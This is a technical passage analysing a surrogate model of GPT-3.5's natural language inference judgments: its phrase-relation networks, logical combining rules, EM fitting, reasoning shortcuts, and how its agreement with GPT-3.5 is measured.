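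The omitted relations sometimes matter. "A man is washing a dog" entails "A dog is getting wet," but the dog is the object of the premise and the subject of the hypothesis. The large network can match the two mentions of the dog, while the small network can compare the hypothesis's "dog" only with the premise's subject, "man," and with its location and clothing, which are missing here.

In the earlier toy network of clashing verbs, a table could list the probability of a clash for every verb pair. There are too many phrases to list in a table here, so each phrase relation has its own feed-forward neural network. Each neural network takes the two phrase vectors, 600 numbers in all, and outputs three probabilities that add up to 1. Braun and Kunz fit these networks without observing any phrase relations.

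The surrogate is therefore readable only down to the relations between phrases. One can see that the location network classifies "grass" and "couch" as contradictory, but not why. The networks also share nothing, so the object network has to learn that dogs are animals even if the subject network already has.

The relation between two phrases can also depend on whether the sentences describe the same scene. "Grass" and "couch" are compatible as words, and like the Pacific and the Atlantic in the sinking boat example, they conflict only if both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues point out that assuming a single event for every pair would make "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradict "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court." A surrogate could produce similar false contradictions whenever it compares different slots. For example, "man" and "uniform"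 refer to different things, but a photo can show both, so their relation should be neutral.

It is also uncertain how well the target model itself can label phrases. Wu and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, the model Braun and Kunz studied, worked examples and asked it to pick out phrases and label the pairs. Its average F score was 42.2, while human annotators scored 71.0 against one another. It did better on contradictions, scoring 58.0 against the annotators' 71.0. This is only weak evidence against the explanatory hypothesis, because a model might compare phrases internally in a way it cannot reproduce on request.

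### The combining rules

Braun and Kunz use three conditions in propositional logic to express how the label depends on the phrase relations. Z is the set of all phrase relations in the network.

| Label | Condition in words | Condition in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | At least one phrase relation is a contradiction. | CC: ∃z ∈ Z: z = contradiction |
| entailment | For every hypothesis phrase, at least one premise phrase entails it. | EC: ∀l ∃k: zₖ,ₗ = entailment |
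| neutral | Neither of the other conditions holds. | NC: ¬CC ∧ ¬EC |

In the small network, k ranges only over the relations that exist. The premise can support the hypothesis's subject, verb and object in three ways each, and its location and clothing in five ways each.

This part of the surrogate has no parameters to fit. P(Y | Z) is 1 for the label whose condition holds and 0 for the others.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether language models' own labels follow rules of this kind. They had six models label 1,000 SNLI pairs and then, in separate prompts, label the premise against each atom of the hypothesis. GPT-4o's label for the whole pair was consistent with its labels for the atoms in 87.9% of cases, compared with 74.4% for GPT-3.5-turbo, which is closely related to Braun and Kunz's target model. When they applied the rules to the atom labels and used the result as the model's answer,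 accuracy fell for all six models, and GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 82.1% to 74.9%.

These mismatches could mean that the models do not combine partial judgments by such rules. They could also arise because a model judges an atom differently in isolation than as part of a sentence, or because some atoms are awkward statements that are hard to label.

### Computing a label

To get the probability of a label Y from the phrases X, the surrogate adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of phrase relations that lead to it:

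P(Y | X) = Σ_Z P(Y, Z | X)
= Σ_Z P(Y | Z, X) P(Z | X)
= Σ_Z P(Y | Z) P(Z | X).

The last step relies on the label being independent of the phrases given the phrase relations, since no arrow leads directly from the phrases to the label. The phrase relations are also independent of one another given the phrases, so P(Z | X) is the product of the separate networks' probabilities.

This example compares only the subjects and verbs of the premise "A man inspects a uniform" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping." Its probabilities are invented.

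| Phrase relation | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| man, man | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| inspects, sleeping | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Two relations with three values each give nine combinations. Each cell below shows a combination's probability and the label the rules assign to it.

| | Verbs: entailment | Verbs: neutral | Verbs: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects: entailment | 0.045, entailment | 0.225, neutral | 0.630, contradiction |
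| Subjects: neutral | 0.004, neutral | 0.020, neutral | 0.056, contradiction |
| Subjects: contradiction | 0.001, contradiction | 0.005, contradiction | 0.014, contradiction |

Adding up the cells for each label gives 0.706 for contradiction, 0.249 for neutral and 0.045 for entailment. The surrogate therefore predicts "contradiction", almost entirely because of the verbs.

The full networks have too many combinations to list, about 1.2 billion for the small one and 847 billion for the large one. Independence provides a shortcut. Let cₖ,ₗ and nₖ,ₗ be the probabilities that a phrase relation is a contradiction or neutral. Then, if contradiction takes priority over entailment,

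P(contradiction) = 1 − Πₖ,ₗ (1 − cₖ,ₗ)

P(entailment) = Πₗ [Πₖ (1 − cₖ,ₗ) − Πₖ nₖ,ₗ],

and neutral gets the rest. For each hypothesis phrase, the bracket is the probability that no premise phrase contradicts it, minus the probability that all its relations are neutral. That leaves the cases in which at least one premise phrase entails it and none contradicts it. In the example, the brackets are 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.90 for the subject and 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 for the verb, and their product is again 0.045.

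### When two conditions hold at once

The shortcut had to assume that one label takes priority because the conditions for contradiction and entailment can both be true. This happens when every hypothesis phrase has a premise phrase that entails it, but another premise phrase contradicts one of the hypothesis phrases. P(Y | Z) is then 1 for both labels, which is not a valid probability distribution.

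The pair "A man is sitting on a treadmill" and "The man is exercising" shows how this could arise. The location, "treadmill", suggests exercise, but the verb, "sitting", rules it out. Both networks include these two relations, and the small network treated "treadmill" as entailing "exercising" in the example about getting into shape. Suppose the subjects match with probability 1 and the other probabilities are as follows.

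| Phrase relation | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| sitting, exercising | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| treadmill, exercising | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The contradiction condition holds with probability 0.804, the entailment condition with probability 0.715 and the neutral condition with probability 0.042. These add up to 1.561 because the contradiction and entailment conditions hold together with probability 0.561. If contradiction takes priority, the probability of entailment falls to 0.154 and the label is contradiction. If entailment takes priority, the probability of contradiction falls to 0.243 and the label is entailment.

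Braun and Kunz do not say which condition takes priority. Contradiction is the sensible choice, because a premise that rules out any part of a hypothesis rules out the whole. Stacey and colleagues state this order explicitly. In their rules, a pair is a contradiction if any piece is contradictory, neutral if no piece is contradictory but at least one is neutral, and an entailment otherwise.

Srikanth and Rudinger, and also Huang, compare each atom with the whole premise and give it a single label, so no atom can be both entailed and contradicted. Braun and Kunz could also avoid this clash by first assigning one relation to each hypothesis phrase, but they would then need a rule for choosing between the treadmill and the sitting.

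### How small errors add up

Under the contradiction condition, one mistaken phrase relation is enough to decide the label. Suppose nothing in a pair of sentences really conflicts, but every phrase relation has a 2% chance of being a contradiction. The probability that the surrogate finds at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40

for the large network and 1 − 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.32 for the small one. To keep the figure at 5% in the large network, each relation's chance of a false contradiction would have to be about 0.2%.

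This hurts entailment most. Suppose the subject and the verb of a hypothesis each have a 0.90 chance of entailment and a 0.10 chance of being neutral. With these two alone, the probability of entailment is 0.81. If the large network's other 23 relations each add a 2% chance of contradiction and no further support, that probability falls to 0.51.

Huang observed this pattern in real classifiers. When a hypothesis had several atoms, strict rules caught most contradictions but also produced false ones and missed many entailments. But Braun and Kunz's large network labeled fewer pairs as contradictions than GPT-3.5 did. Fitting the network apparently kept false contradictions rare, perhaps by lowering the probability of contradiction everywhere, even for phrases that really conflict.

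Other methods combine the phrase relations in softer ways. Wu and colleagues use the highest contradiction probability of any pair as the contradiction score, so 25 pairs at 2% each still give 2%. Their entailment score is the geometric mean of the pairs' entailment probabilities, so it doesn't shrink merely because there are more pairs. Their neutral score is the highest neutral probability times one minus the contradiction score. They then divide each score by the total so that the three add up to 1. Huang instead adds up each label's probabilities across all atoms and chooses the label with the highest total.

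Here are the results of applying each method to the two phrase relations for the sleeping man, with Huang's totals divided by two.

| Method | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and Kunz | 0.706 | 0.249 | 0.045 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.709 | 0.076 | 0.215 |
| Huang | 0.360 | 0.165 | 0.475 |

Adding up the probabilities gives the wrong answer, entailment, because the near-certain match between the two men outweighs the conflict between the verbs. Summing limits the effect of a single error, but it also limits the effect of a single real contradiction, which should be enough to decide the label. Taking the maximum avoids this problem but ignores accumulating evidence. Two pairs that each have a 0.4 chance of contradiction still score 0.4, whereas the strict rules give 0.64.

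Switching methods also changes the hypothesis about how the model decides, because a model that averages its assessments of the pairs would not be applying fixed rules to labeled pairs. A fix closer to Braun and Kunz's hypothesis is to give each pair its most probable label before applying the rules. Small chances of contradiction in twenty-five pairs would then have no effect, but a pair with a 0.45 chance of contradiction and a 0.55 chance of being neutral would also count as neutral.

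### What happens to empty slots

The entailment condition covers all five hypothesis phrases, but few hypotheses have five. They average 8.3 words and punctuation marks, and Bowman and colleagues note that workers tended to keep them as short as possible. Some have no main verb, because workers could write bare noun phrases. "The man is sleeping" fills two slots, and "A man inspects a uniform" fills three. Only six of the large network's 25 phrase relations are between two actual phrases from this pair. In the small network, only two of the 19 are, the two in the worked example.

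Braun and Kunz do not explain how they handle empty slots. If an empty hypothesis slot had to be entailed like any other, "The man is sleeping" could be an entailment only if some premise phrase entailed a missing object, a missing location and missing clothing. Since a phrase's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, an empty phrase would naturally become 300 zeros, and a network could learn to label these zeros "entailment". But any uncertainty about the empty slots would still lower the overall probability. If each of five slots, three of them empty, had a 0.90 chance of entailment, the overall probability of entailment would be 0.59, compared with 0.81 for the two filled slots alone.

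In the treadmill example, "A man exercising" has no object, location or clothing, yet the small network's explanation is the kind that accompanies an entailment, and it gives reasons only for the subject and verb. The large network's explanation for the same pair is the neutral kind. It also covers only the subject and verb, which it lists as lacking support. Empty slots evidently did not block entailment in the small network, so either the program skips them or the networks learned to treat them as entailed.

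Wu and colleagues pair each unmatched phrase with a placeholder whose vector the model learns. "People are shopping for fruit" does not entail "People are shopping for fruit in the market," because nothing in the premise matches "in the market." If the sentences are swapped, the label is entailment, because a premise can contain information that the hypothesis lacks. Placeholder pairs count towards entailment and neutral but never towards contradiction, since missing information cannot contradict anything. The same restriction would help Braun and Kunz's networks, because most of the relations that could produce a false contradiction for the sleeping man involve an empty slot.

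Skipping empty hypothesis slots is reasonable only if they are really empty. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "Two dogs are running to catch a stick," the correct label is neutral. The hypothesis may pass the filter despite its extra verb, as "tries to get himself into shape" did. If the program then records only "dogs" and "running", the premise entails both phrases, and the surrogate outputs "entailment" because the program left out "to catch a stick".

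## Fitting the network when phrase relations are never observed

SNLI labels sentence pairs but not the phrase pairs within them. It labels "A man inspects a uniform" and "The man is sleeping" a contradiction, for example, but doesn't specify whether the conflict is between the verbs, the subjects or something else. The surrogate's small neural networks, one per phrase relation, therefore have no phrase-level labels to train on.

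One crude solution is to give every phrase pair the label of its sentence pair, but in a contradictory sentence pair this would teach the subject network that "man" contradicts "man". Wu and colleagues tried this as a baseline, which labeled 85.8% of sentence pairs correctly. Its average phrase F score was 52.5, compared with 56.0–59.9 for the main versions of their classifier, which learned phrase labels through combining rules. The baseline partly worked, probably because "man" is also paired with "man" in many entailments, so some of the errors cancel out.

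Braun and Kunz use *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. EM alternates between guessing the hidden values using the current parameters and refitting the parameters to those guesses.

### Guessing, rejecting and retraining

One round of Braun and Kunz's procedure has three steps.

1. For each sentence pair, the program draws a value for every phrase relation at random, using the current networks' probabilities.
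2. It applies the combining rules to the draw. If the resulting label differs from the observed one, it throws the whole draw away and tries again until it has enough accepted draws.
3. It retrains each network on the accepted draws, with the two phrases as input and the drawn relation as the right answer.

The next round starts from the retrained networks. Throwing away draws that fail a condition is called *rejection sampling*, and Bayes' rule justifies it here. If θ stands for the networks' current weights, x for the phrases and y for the observed label, then

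P(Z | x, y, θ) ∝ P(y | Z) P(Z | x, θ).

The factor P(y | Z) is 1 if the rules turn Z into y and 0 otherwise, so the accepted draws follow exactly the distribution on the left. The phrase relations are independent of one another given the phrases, so each network can be retrained separately as an ordinary three-way classifier.

In the earlier example with the sleeping man, the subjects had probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for entailment, neutral and contradiction, and the verbs had 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. The table shows how each possible observed label affects the draws.

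| Observed label | Draws accepted | Verbs: entailment | Verbs: neutral | Verbs: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contradiction | 70.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| neutral | 24.9% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0% |
| entailment | 4.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the correct label, contradiction, the verbs conflict in about 99% of the accepted draws, so retraining pushes the verb network towards classifying "inspects" and "sleeping" as contradictory. It also pushes the subject network slightly towards contradiction, because the subjects conflict in 2.8% of the accepted draws, up from 2.0% before. Other sentence pairs should correct this, because training on a pair labeled entailment or neutral pushes the subject network away from classifying "man" and "man" as contradictory.

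If the observed label were entailment, the program would accept only about one draw in 22, and in every accepted draw "inspects" would entail "sleeping". The procedure treats every label as correct and finds whichever phrase relations could have produced it, however low a probability the networks gave them.

### The cost of rejection

Accepting one draw in 22 takes little compute, but accepted draws can be much rarer early in the fitting. Suppose that every network starts by giving each relation a probability of one third, that empty slots count like any others, and that contradiction takes priority when its condition and the entailment condition both hold. The average number of draws per accepted draw is then as follows.

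| Observed label | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | 1 | 1 |
| entailment | about 29,600 | about 3,500 |
| neutral | about 172,000 | about 6,000 |

Almost every early draw contains a contradiction, and one is enough to rule out the other two labels. Starting the networks with a low probability of contradiction would mostly prevent this.

Braun and Kunz leave open which condition takes priority, and this choice also affects what the networks learn. Without a priority, a draw that meets both conditions would satisfy either label. At the same starting point, about 49% of the large network's draws would then satisfy the entailment label, and nearly all of them would contain at least one contradiction. The networks would therefore learn little from pairs labeled entailment about which phrases are compatible.

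One can also fit the network without sampling. When contradiction takes priority, the label probabilities have the short formulas worked out earlier, so one can adjust the weights directly to make the observed labels more probable. Wu and colleagues train their classifier this way, using their softer rules. Either method can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the result may depend on the starting weights.

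### A good fit with the wrong meaning

Fitting trains the networks only to produce the right combined label, so a phrase relation, like the "clash" node in the toy network, need not match its name.

This problem is well known in *neuro-symbolic* AI, where neural networks produce named concepts and logical rules turn them into a label, as in Braun and Kunz's surrogate. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. The car can learn a "red light" concept that responds to both and still stop whenever it should. But if a new rule lets it drive on in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, it may fail to register a person in the road and keep driving. Marconato and colleagues call it a *reasoning shortcut* when the labels are right but the concepts do not mean what their names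 suggest.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If swapping two concepts leaves every label unchanged, the labels cannot distinguish them. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) points out that the intended and unintended concepts can make the observed labels equally likely. More training on the same labels therefore doesn't help.

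Braun and Kunz's contradiction condition is an "or" over all the phrase relations, so it has the same symmetry as the car's rule. The harm is limited because each network receives only its own two phrases. The network that compares the premise's subject with the hypothesis's verb receives "man" and "sleeping" but never "inspects", so it cannot fully replace the verb network, but it can still learn that "sleeping" usually means contradiction.

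EM could teach this network that "man" and "sleeping" conflict. Suppose the network starts with a 0.30 probability that they do, while the verb network gives 0.70 for whichever premise verb it sees. If the label is contradiction and no other relation conflicts, the subject–verb relation is contradictory in 0.30 / 0.79, or 38%, of the accepted draws. The same two words appear with many different premise verbs. If those examples are all labelled contradiction and the verb network stays at 0.70, the probability rises to 0.47 in the next round, then to 0.56 and 0.64, and keeps rising towards 1. The surrogate would then wrongly label "A man is napping on a bench" and "The man is sleeping" a contradiction. A few pairs like this one would slow the rise, but SNLI has few of them compared with its many contradictions about sleeping.

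Empty slots may make this even easier. Most premises mention no clothing. If the program represents missing clothing as 300 zeros, the network meant to compare the premise's clothing with the hypothesis's verb usually receives information only about the verb, so it has to classify from the hypothesis alone.

Wu and colleagues' results show that an NLI model can get better at labeling sentence pairs while getting worse at identifying how their phrases relate. When they replaced their combining rules with a plain average over the phrase pairs, sentence accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.0%, but the average phrase F score fell from 56.0 to 49.8. They attribute this to the average becoming a vote among several classifiers that each used the whole sentence. Their most accurate version labeled 87.6% of sentence pairs correctly but scored only 40.0 on contradictory phrases, compared with 71.0 for human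 annotators. Some of that gap comes from errors in finding and matching the phrases, which also lower the score.

Braun and Kunz's phrase vectors rule out this shortcut. But Braun and Kunz have no human phrase labels to check for other shortcuts, and label agreement would not reveal those shortcuts.

### Anchoring the hidden variables

Braun and Kunz did not use *regularisation* but suggest it as a possible improvement. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalising large weights. It should help stop the network from memorising coincidences, such as a rare verb that happened to appear in two contradictions. It seems much less useful against the "sleeping" cue, which is the kind of common, reliable and simple pattern that a regularised network keeps.

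Removing arrows is more targeted. The small network has no relation between the premise's subject and the hypothesis's verb, so it could not show the drift from 0.30 to 0.64. It also agreed with GPT-3.5 more often than the large network did, and Braun and Kunz suspect that the extra connections led the large network to rely on incorrect cues. That is plausible, though the large network also has more chances to produce a false contradiction by accident. The small network still compares the hypothesis's verb with the premise's location and clothing, so it could still pick up the cue through those relations.

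Removing an arrow makes a relation neutral in every sentence, even in real exceptions such as the washed dog that gets wet. A *soft prior* instead makes "neutral" likely for that relation unless the data strongly favor another. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) finds that such background knowledge improves the learned concepts only where it resolves an ambiguity that the labels leave open. By that standard, a prior that "man" entails "man" would add little, because the surrogate already learns this from thousands of entailments. It would benefit more from a prior that clothing is rarely relevant to whether someone is asleep.

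The most direct remedy is to label some phrase pairs by hand. This fits easily into EM, since the program can also reject any draw that disagrees with a known phrase relation. A few labels have worked very well on images. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) introduces a method that compares inputs with labeled prototypes, and reports that one labeled example per concept raised the average F score on the concepts from 4% to 96% in a task with handwritten digits and from 25% to 94% in one with geometric patterns. Phrase relations will probably need many more labels, because images of the digit 3 resemble one another, whereas "inspects, sleeping" and "running, sitting" share little except being contradictory. Human annotators also disagree about some phrases.

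Hand-labeled phrases also pose a problem for a surrogate, because they tie the variables to what people mean by contradiction, while the surrogate is supposed to describe what GPT-3.5 does. If GPT-3.5 treated a pair of verbs as neutral and people labeled it a contradiction, the human label would force the surrogate to get that pair wrong. The labels would therefore narrow the explanatory hypothesis to the claim that GPT-3.5 judges phrases roughly as people do. This restriction seems worthwhile, because without some such constraint a phrase relation can mean almost anything that yields the right inference labels, and the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute.

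An easier check is to fit the network several times from different starting weights. If the runs agree on the sentence labels but not on the phrase relations, the labels evidently do not determine the relations. Agreement on the relations too would be less informative, since every run could have learned the same cue.

### Gold labels or the target model's labels

It is unclear whether Braun and Kunz fitted the networks to GPT-3.5's labels or to human ones. A surrogate normally learns from the target model's outputs, and they describe LIME and similar methods that way. But when they explain their own fitting, they mention only observed values of X and Y, and the only dataset they name is e-SNLI, which comes with human gold labels. The code released with the paper should show which labels they used.

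Several details weakly suggest that the networks were trained on gold labels. Braun and Kunz describe prompting GPT-3.5 only after the surrogate is complete, to compare the two, and they don't mention having it label the training data, which would have been a large job. In her dissertation, *Understanding Large Language Models*, Kunz (2024) writes that the network performed too poorly to closely resemble GPT-3.5, which sounds like a description of a classifier trained to do inference itself rather than to imitate GPT-3.5. The shares of neutral labels also fit this reading. The precision and recall figures in Braun and Kunz's paper imply that GPT-3.5 labeled about 17% of the evaluation pairs neutral, compared with 32% for the gold labels, 31% for the small network and 46% for the large one. A network trained on GPT-3.5's labels should have learned to use "neutral" sparingly. However, the large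 network's share is far from both GPT-3.5's and the gold labels', so a poor fit could also explain these numbers.

If Braun and Kunz did use gold labels, the network is a separate NLI classifier built on the same explanatory hypothesis, not a surrogate in the usual sense. Its agreement with GPT-3.5 then partly reflects how often both are right. GPT-3.5 matched the gold labels on 80.7% of the pairs, so a network that reproduced those labels perfectly would agree with GPT-3.5 at the same rate. On the remaining 19.3%, fitting would have pushed the network away from GPT-3.5's answer. These pairs are among the most useful for a surrogate because they show how GPT-3.5 differs from a competent human reader.

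Training on GPT-3.5's labels would also change what the probabilities mean. State and colleagues note that when a decision tree serves as a surrogate, its confidence in a prediction estimates how likely the complex model is to make the same prediction. The 0.706 for the sleeping man could be read this way only if the network had learned from GPT-3.5's labels. With gold labels, it estimates how likely the annotators were to choose "contradiction", and any cues in the network come from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote SNLI.

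Braun and Kunz consider two possible causes of low agreement, a wrong hypothesis and a flawed implementation. There would then be a third, that the network may never have been fitted to the model it was meant to imitate. One could test for this by fitting the same network twice, once to the gold labels and once to the target model's labels, and comparing how often each version agrees with the target on new pairs where the target's label differs from the gold label. If the version fitted to the target's labels agreed no more often, the choice of labels would not explain the low agreement. This test would require a large set of saved labels for text-davinci-003, which has been retired, but anyone could collect the labels from a current model.

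## Measuring agreement on labels

### How GPT-3.5 labeled the pairs

Braun and Kunz gave GPT-3.5 this instruction: "Classify into entailment, neutral, and contradiction and justify the decision." Six solved examples followed, two for each label, drawn at random from the training data. Each example had a premise, a hypothesis, a label and a reason. The prompt ended with a new premise and hypothesis, for which GPT-3.5 wrote a label and a self-explanation. The format came from earlier work that used 50 examples, but Braun and Kunz found that six were enough for the newer model.

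GPT-3.5 wrote its label before its reason, so writing the reason can't have helped it choose. But the prompt already contained the request for a reason and the sample reasons, which could have affected the label. Braun and Kunz do not report running any prompt more than once, or trying another instruction or set of examples. Their comparison therefore covers GPT-3.5's labels under one instruction and one set of examples, while their explanatory hypothesis is about how it performs NLI in general.

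### The measures

GPT-3.5's label, not the gold label, is the reference for every measure below.

- Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two labels match. Here it is the same thing as label agreement.
- Precision for a label, such as "neutral", is the share of the surrogate's neutral pairs that GPT-3.5 also called neutral.
- Recall for "neutral" is the share of GPT-3.5's neutral pairs that the surrogate also called neutral.
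- F1 combines a label's precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. The average F1 gives all three labels equal weight, however rare they are.
- Cohen's kappa is accuracy corrected for chance.

The formula for kappa is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the accuracy and Pₑ is the accuracy expected by chance. To get Pₑ, one multiplies the two labelers' shares for each label and adds up the products. If both answer "contradiction" 50% of the time, "entailment" 30% and "neutral" 20%, then Pₑ = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and an accuracy of 0.60 gives a kappa of about 0.35. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes kappa as the proportion of agreement that remains after removing chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate and negative for anything worse.

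### How often a model agrees with itself

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose that GPT-3.5 labels some pair a contradiction 70% of the time, neutral 20% and an entailment 10%. A surrogate that always gives this pair the same label can match at most 70% of those answers. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, calls the other 30% the model's self-consistency error. If p_c(x) is the probability that the model gives pair x the label c, the best possible agreement on that pair is

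max_c p_c(x).

The average of this quantity over all pairs is an upper limit on label agreement for any such surrogate, even one built on a perfectly accurate explanatory hypothesis.

Estimating the ceiling requires repeated calls. With one call per pair, every model looks perfectly consistent, and with a few calls it still looks more consistent than it is. Nowak derives how to divide a fixed number of calls between prompts and repeats when there are two possible labels. For 10,000 calls, the formula gives about 63 prompts with 160 repeats each. It is designed for the worst case, a model that is nearly undecided, so a steadier model should need fewer repeats.

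Labeling every pair twice takes less computation and still bounds the ceiling. In the example above, two runs would agree with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, which is lower than the ceiling of 0.70. In general, if two runs agree at rate *a*, the ceiling lies between *a* and √*a*. If the runs agree on 95% of pairs, for example, the ceiling is between 95% and 97.5%.

Setting the temperature to 0 should make a model always choose its most probable next word, but some variation remains. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a language model acting as a judge at this setting gave the same label in 93–97% of cases when it got the same prompt again. Kappa was 0.90–0.95 for identical reruns, but only 0.68–0.72 after an equivalent rewrite of the prompt. It fell to 0.55–0.57 when neutral codes replaced the label names, with the definitions unchanged. The names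 of NLI labels could have a similar effect, since "neutral" has an everyday meaning that may influence a model regardless of how the phrases relate.

Rewording the problem itself also changes answers. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked about the order of people in a line, wording each problem in two equivalent ways, such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is behind Amy." GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to both versions 87.9% of the time, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, 85.7%. Some of these problems involved 1,024 people, so agreement on short SNLI pairs is probably higher. On the same range of problems, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's agreement from 79.2% with no reasoning to 99.4% with high reasoning effort.

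The examples in the prompt also affect the labels, at least for small models. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a single solved example before each MultiNLI pair. When the example was an entailment, the model used the three labels in almost exactly the gold proportions. When it was neutral, about 30% of the model's labels would have had to change to match the gold proportions. Gemma 2 9B was steadier, at 12%. In *The ICL Consistency Test*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) compared eight models' NLI labels across 96 prompt set-ups. When they changed one feature of the prompt, the kappa between a model's labels before and after the change was never above 0.75.

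Some of this sensitivity may come from how researchers score answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models, including versions of GPT and Gemini, and found modern models less sensitive than previously believed. It attributes much of the reported sensitivity to rigid answer matching and to scoring by label probabilities. Dikaios and colleagues did score by label probabilities. But Weber and colleagues got the same results whether or not they restricted the model to the permitted labels, so scoring probably doesn't explain all of the sensitivity.

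Anyone building a surrogate therefore needs to measure how often the target model gives the same label again, both when the prompt is identical and when it is reworded. The rate for identical prompts limits how closely a surrogate can agree with labels collected under a single prompt. The rate for reworded prompts limits agreement with the model's labels across prompts, which is closer to what a global surrogate is supposed to imitate.

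### Braun and Kunz's results

The table compares three sets of labels with GPT-3.5's. The gold labels serve as a benchmark.

| Measure | Large network | Small network | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.468 | 0.556 | 0.807 |
| Average F1 | 0.449 | 0.545 | 0.788 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.219 | 0.339 | 0.709 |
| Contradiction: precision | 0.763 | 0.713 | 0.949 |
| Contradiction: recall | 0.286 | 0.576 | 0.899 |
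| Entailment: precision | 0.619 | 0.667 | 0.968 |
| Entailment: recall | 0.549 | 0.573 | 0.704 |
| Neutral: precision | 0.242 | 0.299 | 0.485 |
| Neutral: recall | 0.630 | 0.528 | 0.887 |

Both networks agreed with GPT-3.5 much less often than the gold labels did. The small network did better than the large one on everything except contradiction precision and neutral recall. They differed most on contradictions, where the large network found only 29% of the pairs GPT-3.5 labeled contradictions and the small one found 58%. Both did badly on neutral pairs. When the large network labeled a pair neutral, GPT-3.5 gave it the same label only 24% of the time.

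Braun and Kunz do not report how many pairs these figures cover. The 95% margin of error on the networks' accuracies would be about 4 points with 500 pairs and about 2 points with 3,000. In either case, both networks would remain far below the gold labels.

GPT-3.5's inconsistency cannot explain most of this gap. The gold labels assign one fixed label to each pair, so the ceiling applies to them too. Since they matched 80.7% of GPT-3.5's answers, the ceiling under this prompt must be about 81% or higher. Random variation in GPT-3.5's answers therefore accounts for at most about 19 points of disagreement, while the small network disagreed on more than 40% of pairs.

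### What the table implies

The table doesn't state how often GPT-3.5 gave each label, but one can calculate it. Accuracy is the average of the three recalls, weighted by how often GPT-3.5 used each label. Let *e*, *c* and *n* be its shares of entailment, contradiction and neutral. The gold labels and the large network then give two equations, and the shares must add up to 1:

0.704*e* + 0.899*c* + 0.887*n* = 0.807

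0.549*e* + 0.286*c* + 0.630*n* = 0.468

*e* + *c* + *n* = 1.

The solution is about 46% entailment, 36% contradiction and 18% neutral. Calculating from the precisions instead gives a neutral share between 17% and 18%, because the published figures are rounded. The precisions then give the other label shares. All the figures in this table are calculated, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

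| Source of labels | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| Large network | 41% | 14% | 46% |
| Small network | 40% | 29% | 31% |
| Gold labels | 34% | 34% | 32% |

A program that ignored both sentences and always answered "entailment" would therefore have agreed with GPT-3.5 about 46% of the time, almost as often as the large network's 46.8%. But its kappa would have been 0, while the large network's was 0.219, so the network did learn something about how GPT-3.5's labels vary from pair to pair. Label agreement alone would not have shown this, and a reader who didn't know GPT-3.5's label shares could have taken 46.8% for a much better result than it is.

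The paper's accuracy of 0.556 for the small network is probably a misprint. Weighting the network's recalls by the same shares gives 0.566, and the printed kappa supports this higher figure. Chance agreement between the small network and GPT-3.5 is about 0.344, so an accuracy of 0.566 gives a kappa of (0.566 − 0.344) / (1 − 0.344), or about 0.34, while 0.556 would give 0.32. The recalls would average 0.556 only if GPT-3.5 had called about 40% of the pairs neutral. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion, but the calculations below use 0.566.

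The networks' errors came mostly from predicting "neutral" too often. In about two-thirds of the large network's disagreements with GPT-3.5, and half of the small network's, the network predicted neutral and GPT-3.5 did not.

### Agreement that comes from being accurate

An ordinary NLI classifier would have agreed with GPT-3.5 more often than either surrogate did, assuming it is as accurate on Braun and Kunz's filtered pairs as on SNLI as a whole. According to *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), a trained version of the language model DeBERTa labels around 90% of SNLI pairs correctly, and the best reported system labels 94.7% correctly. GPT-3.5 differed from the gold labels on 19.3% of pairs. Even if a 90%-accurate classifier made all its errors on other pairs, both would give the gold label on the remaining 70.7%. For the best system, this minimum agreement is 75.4%.

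By the same reasoning, any classifier that labels at least 76% of the pairs correctly must agree with GPT-3.5 at least as often as the small network did, regardless of how it works or whether anyone can understand it. Braun and Kunz suggest that an explanatory hypothesis adapted to a 2023 rule-based model by Stacey and colleagues could overlap considerably more with GPT-3.5's predictions, because that model performs well on NLI. It probably would, but higher accuracy alone would produce that overlap, so the overlap would be weak evidence that GPT-3.5 follows similar rules.

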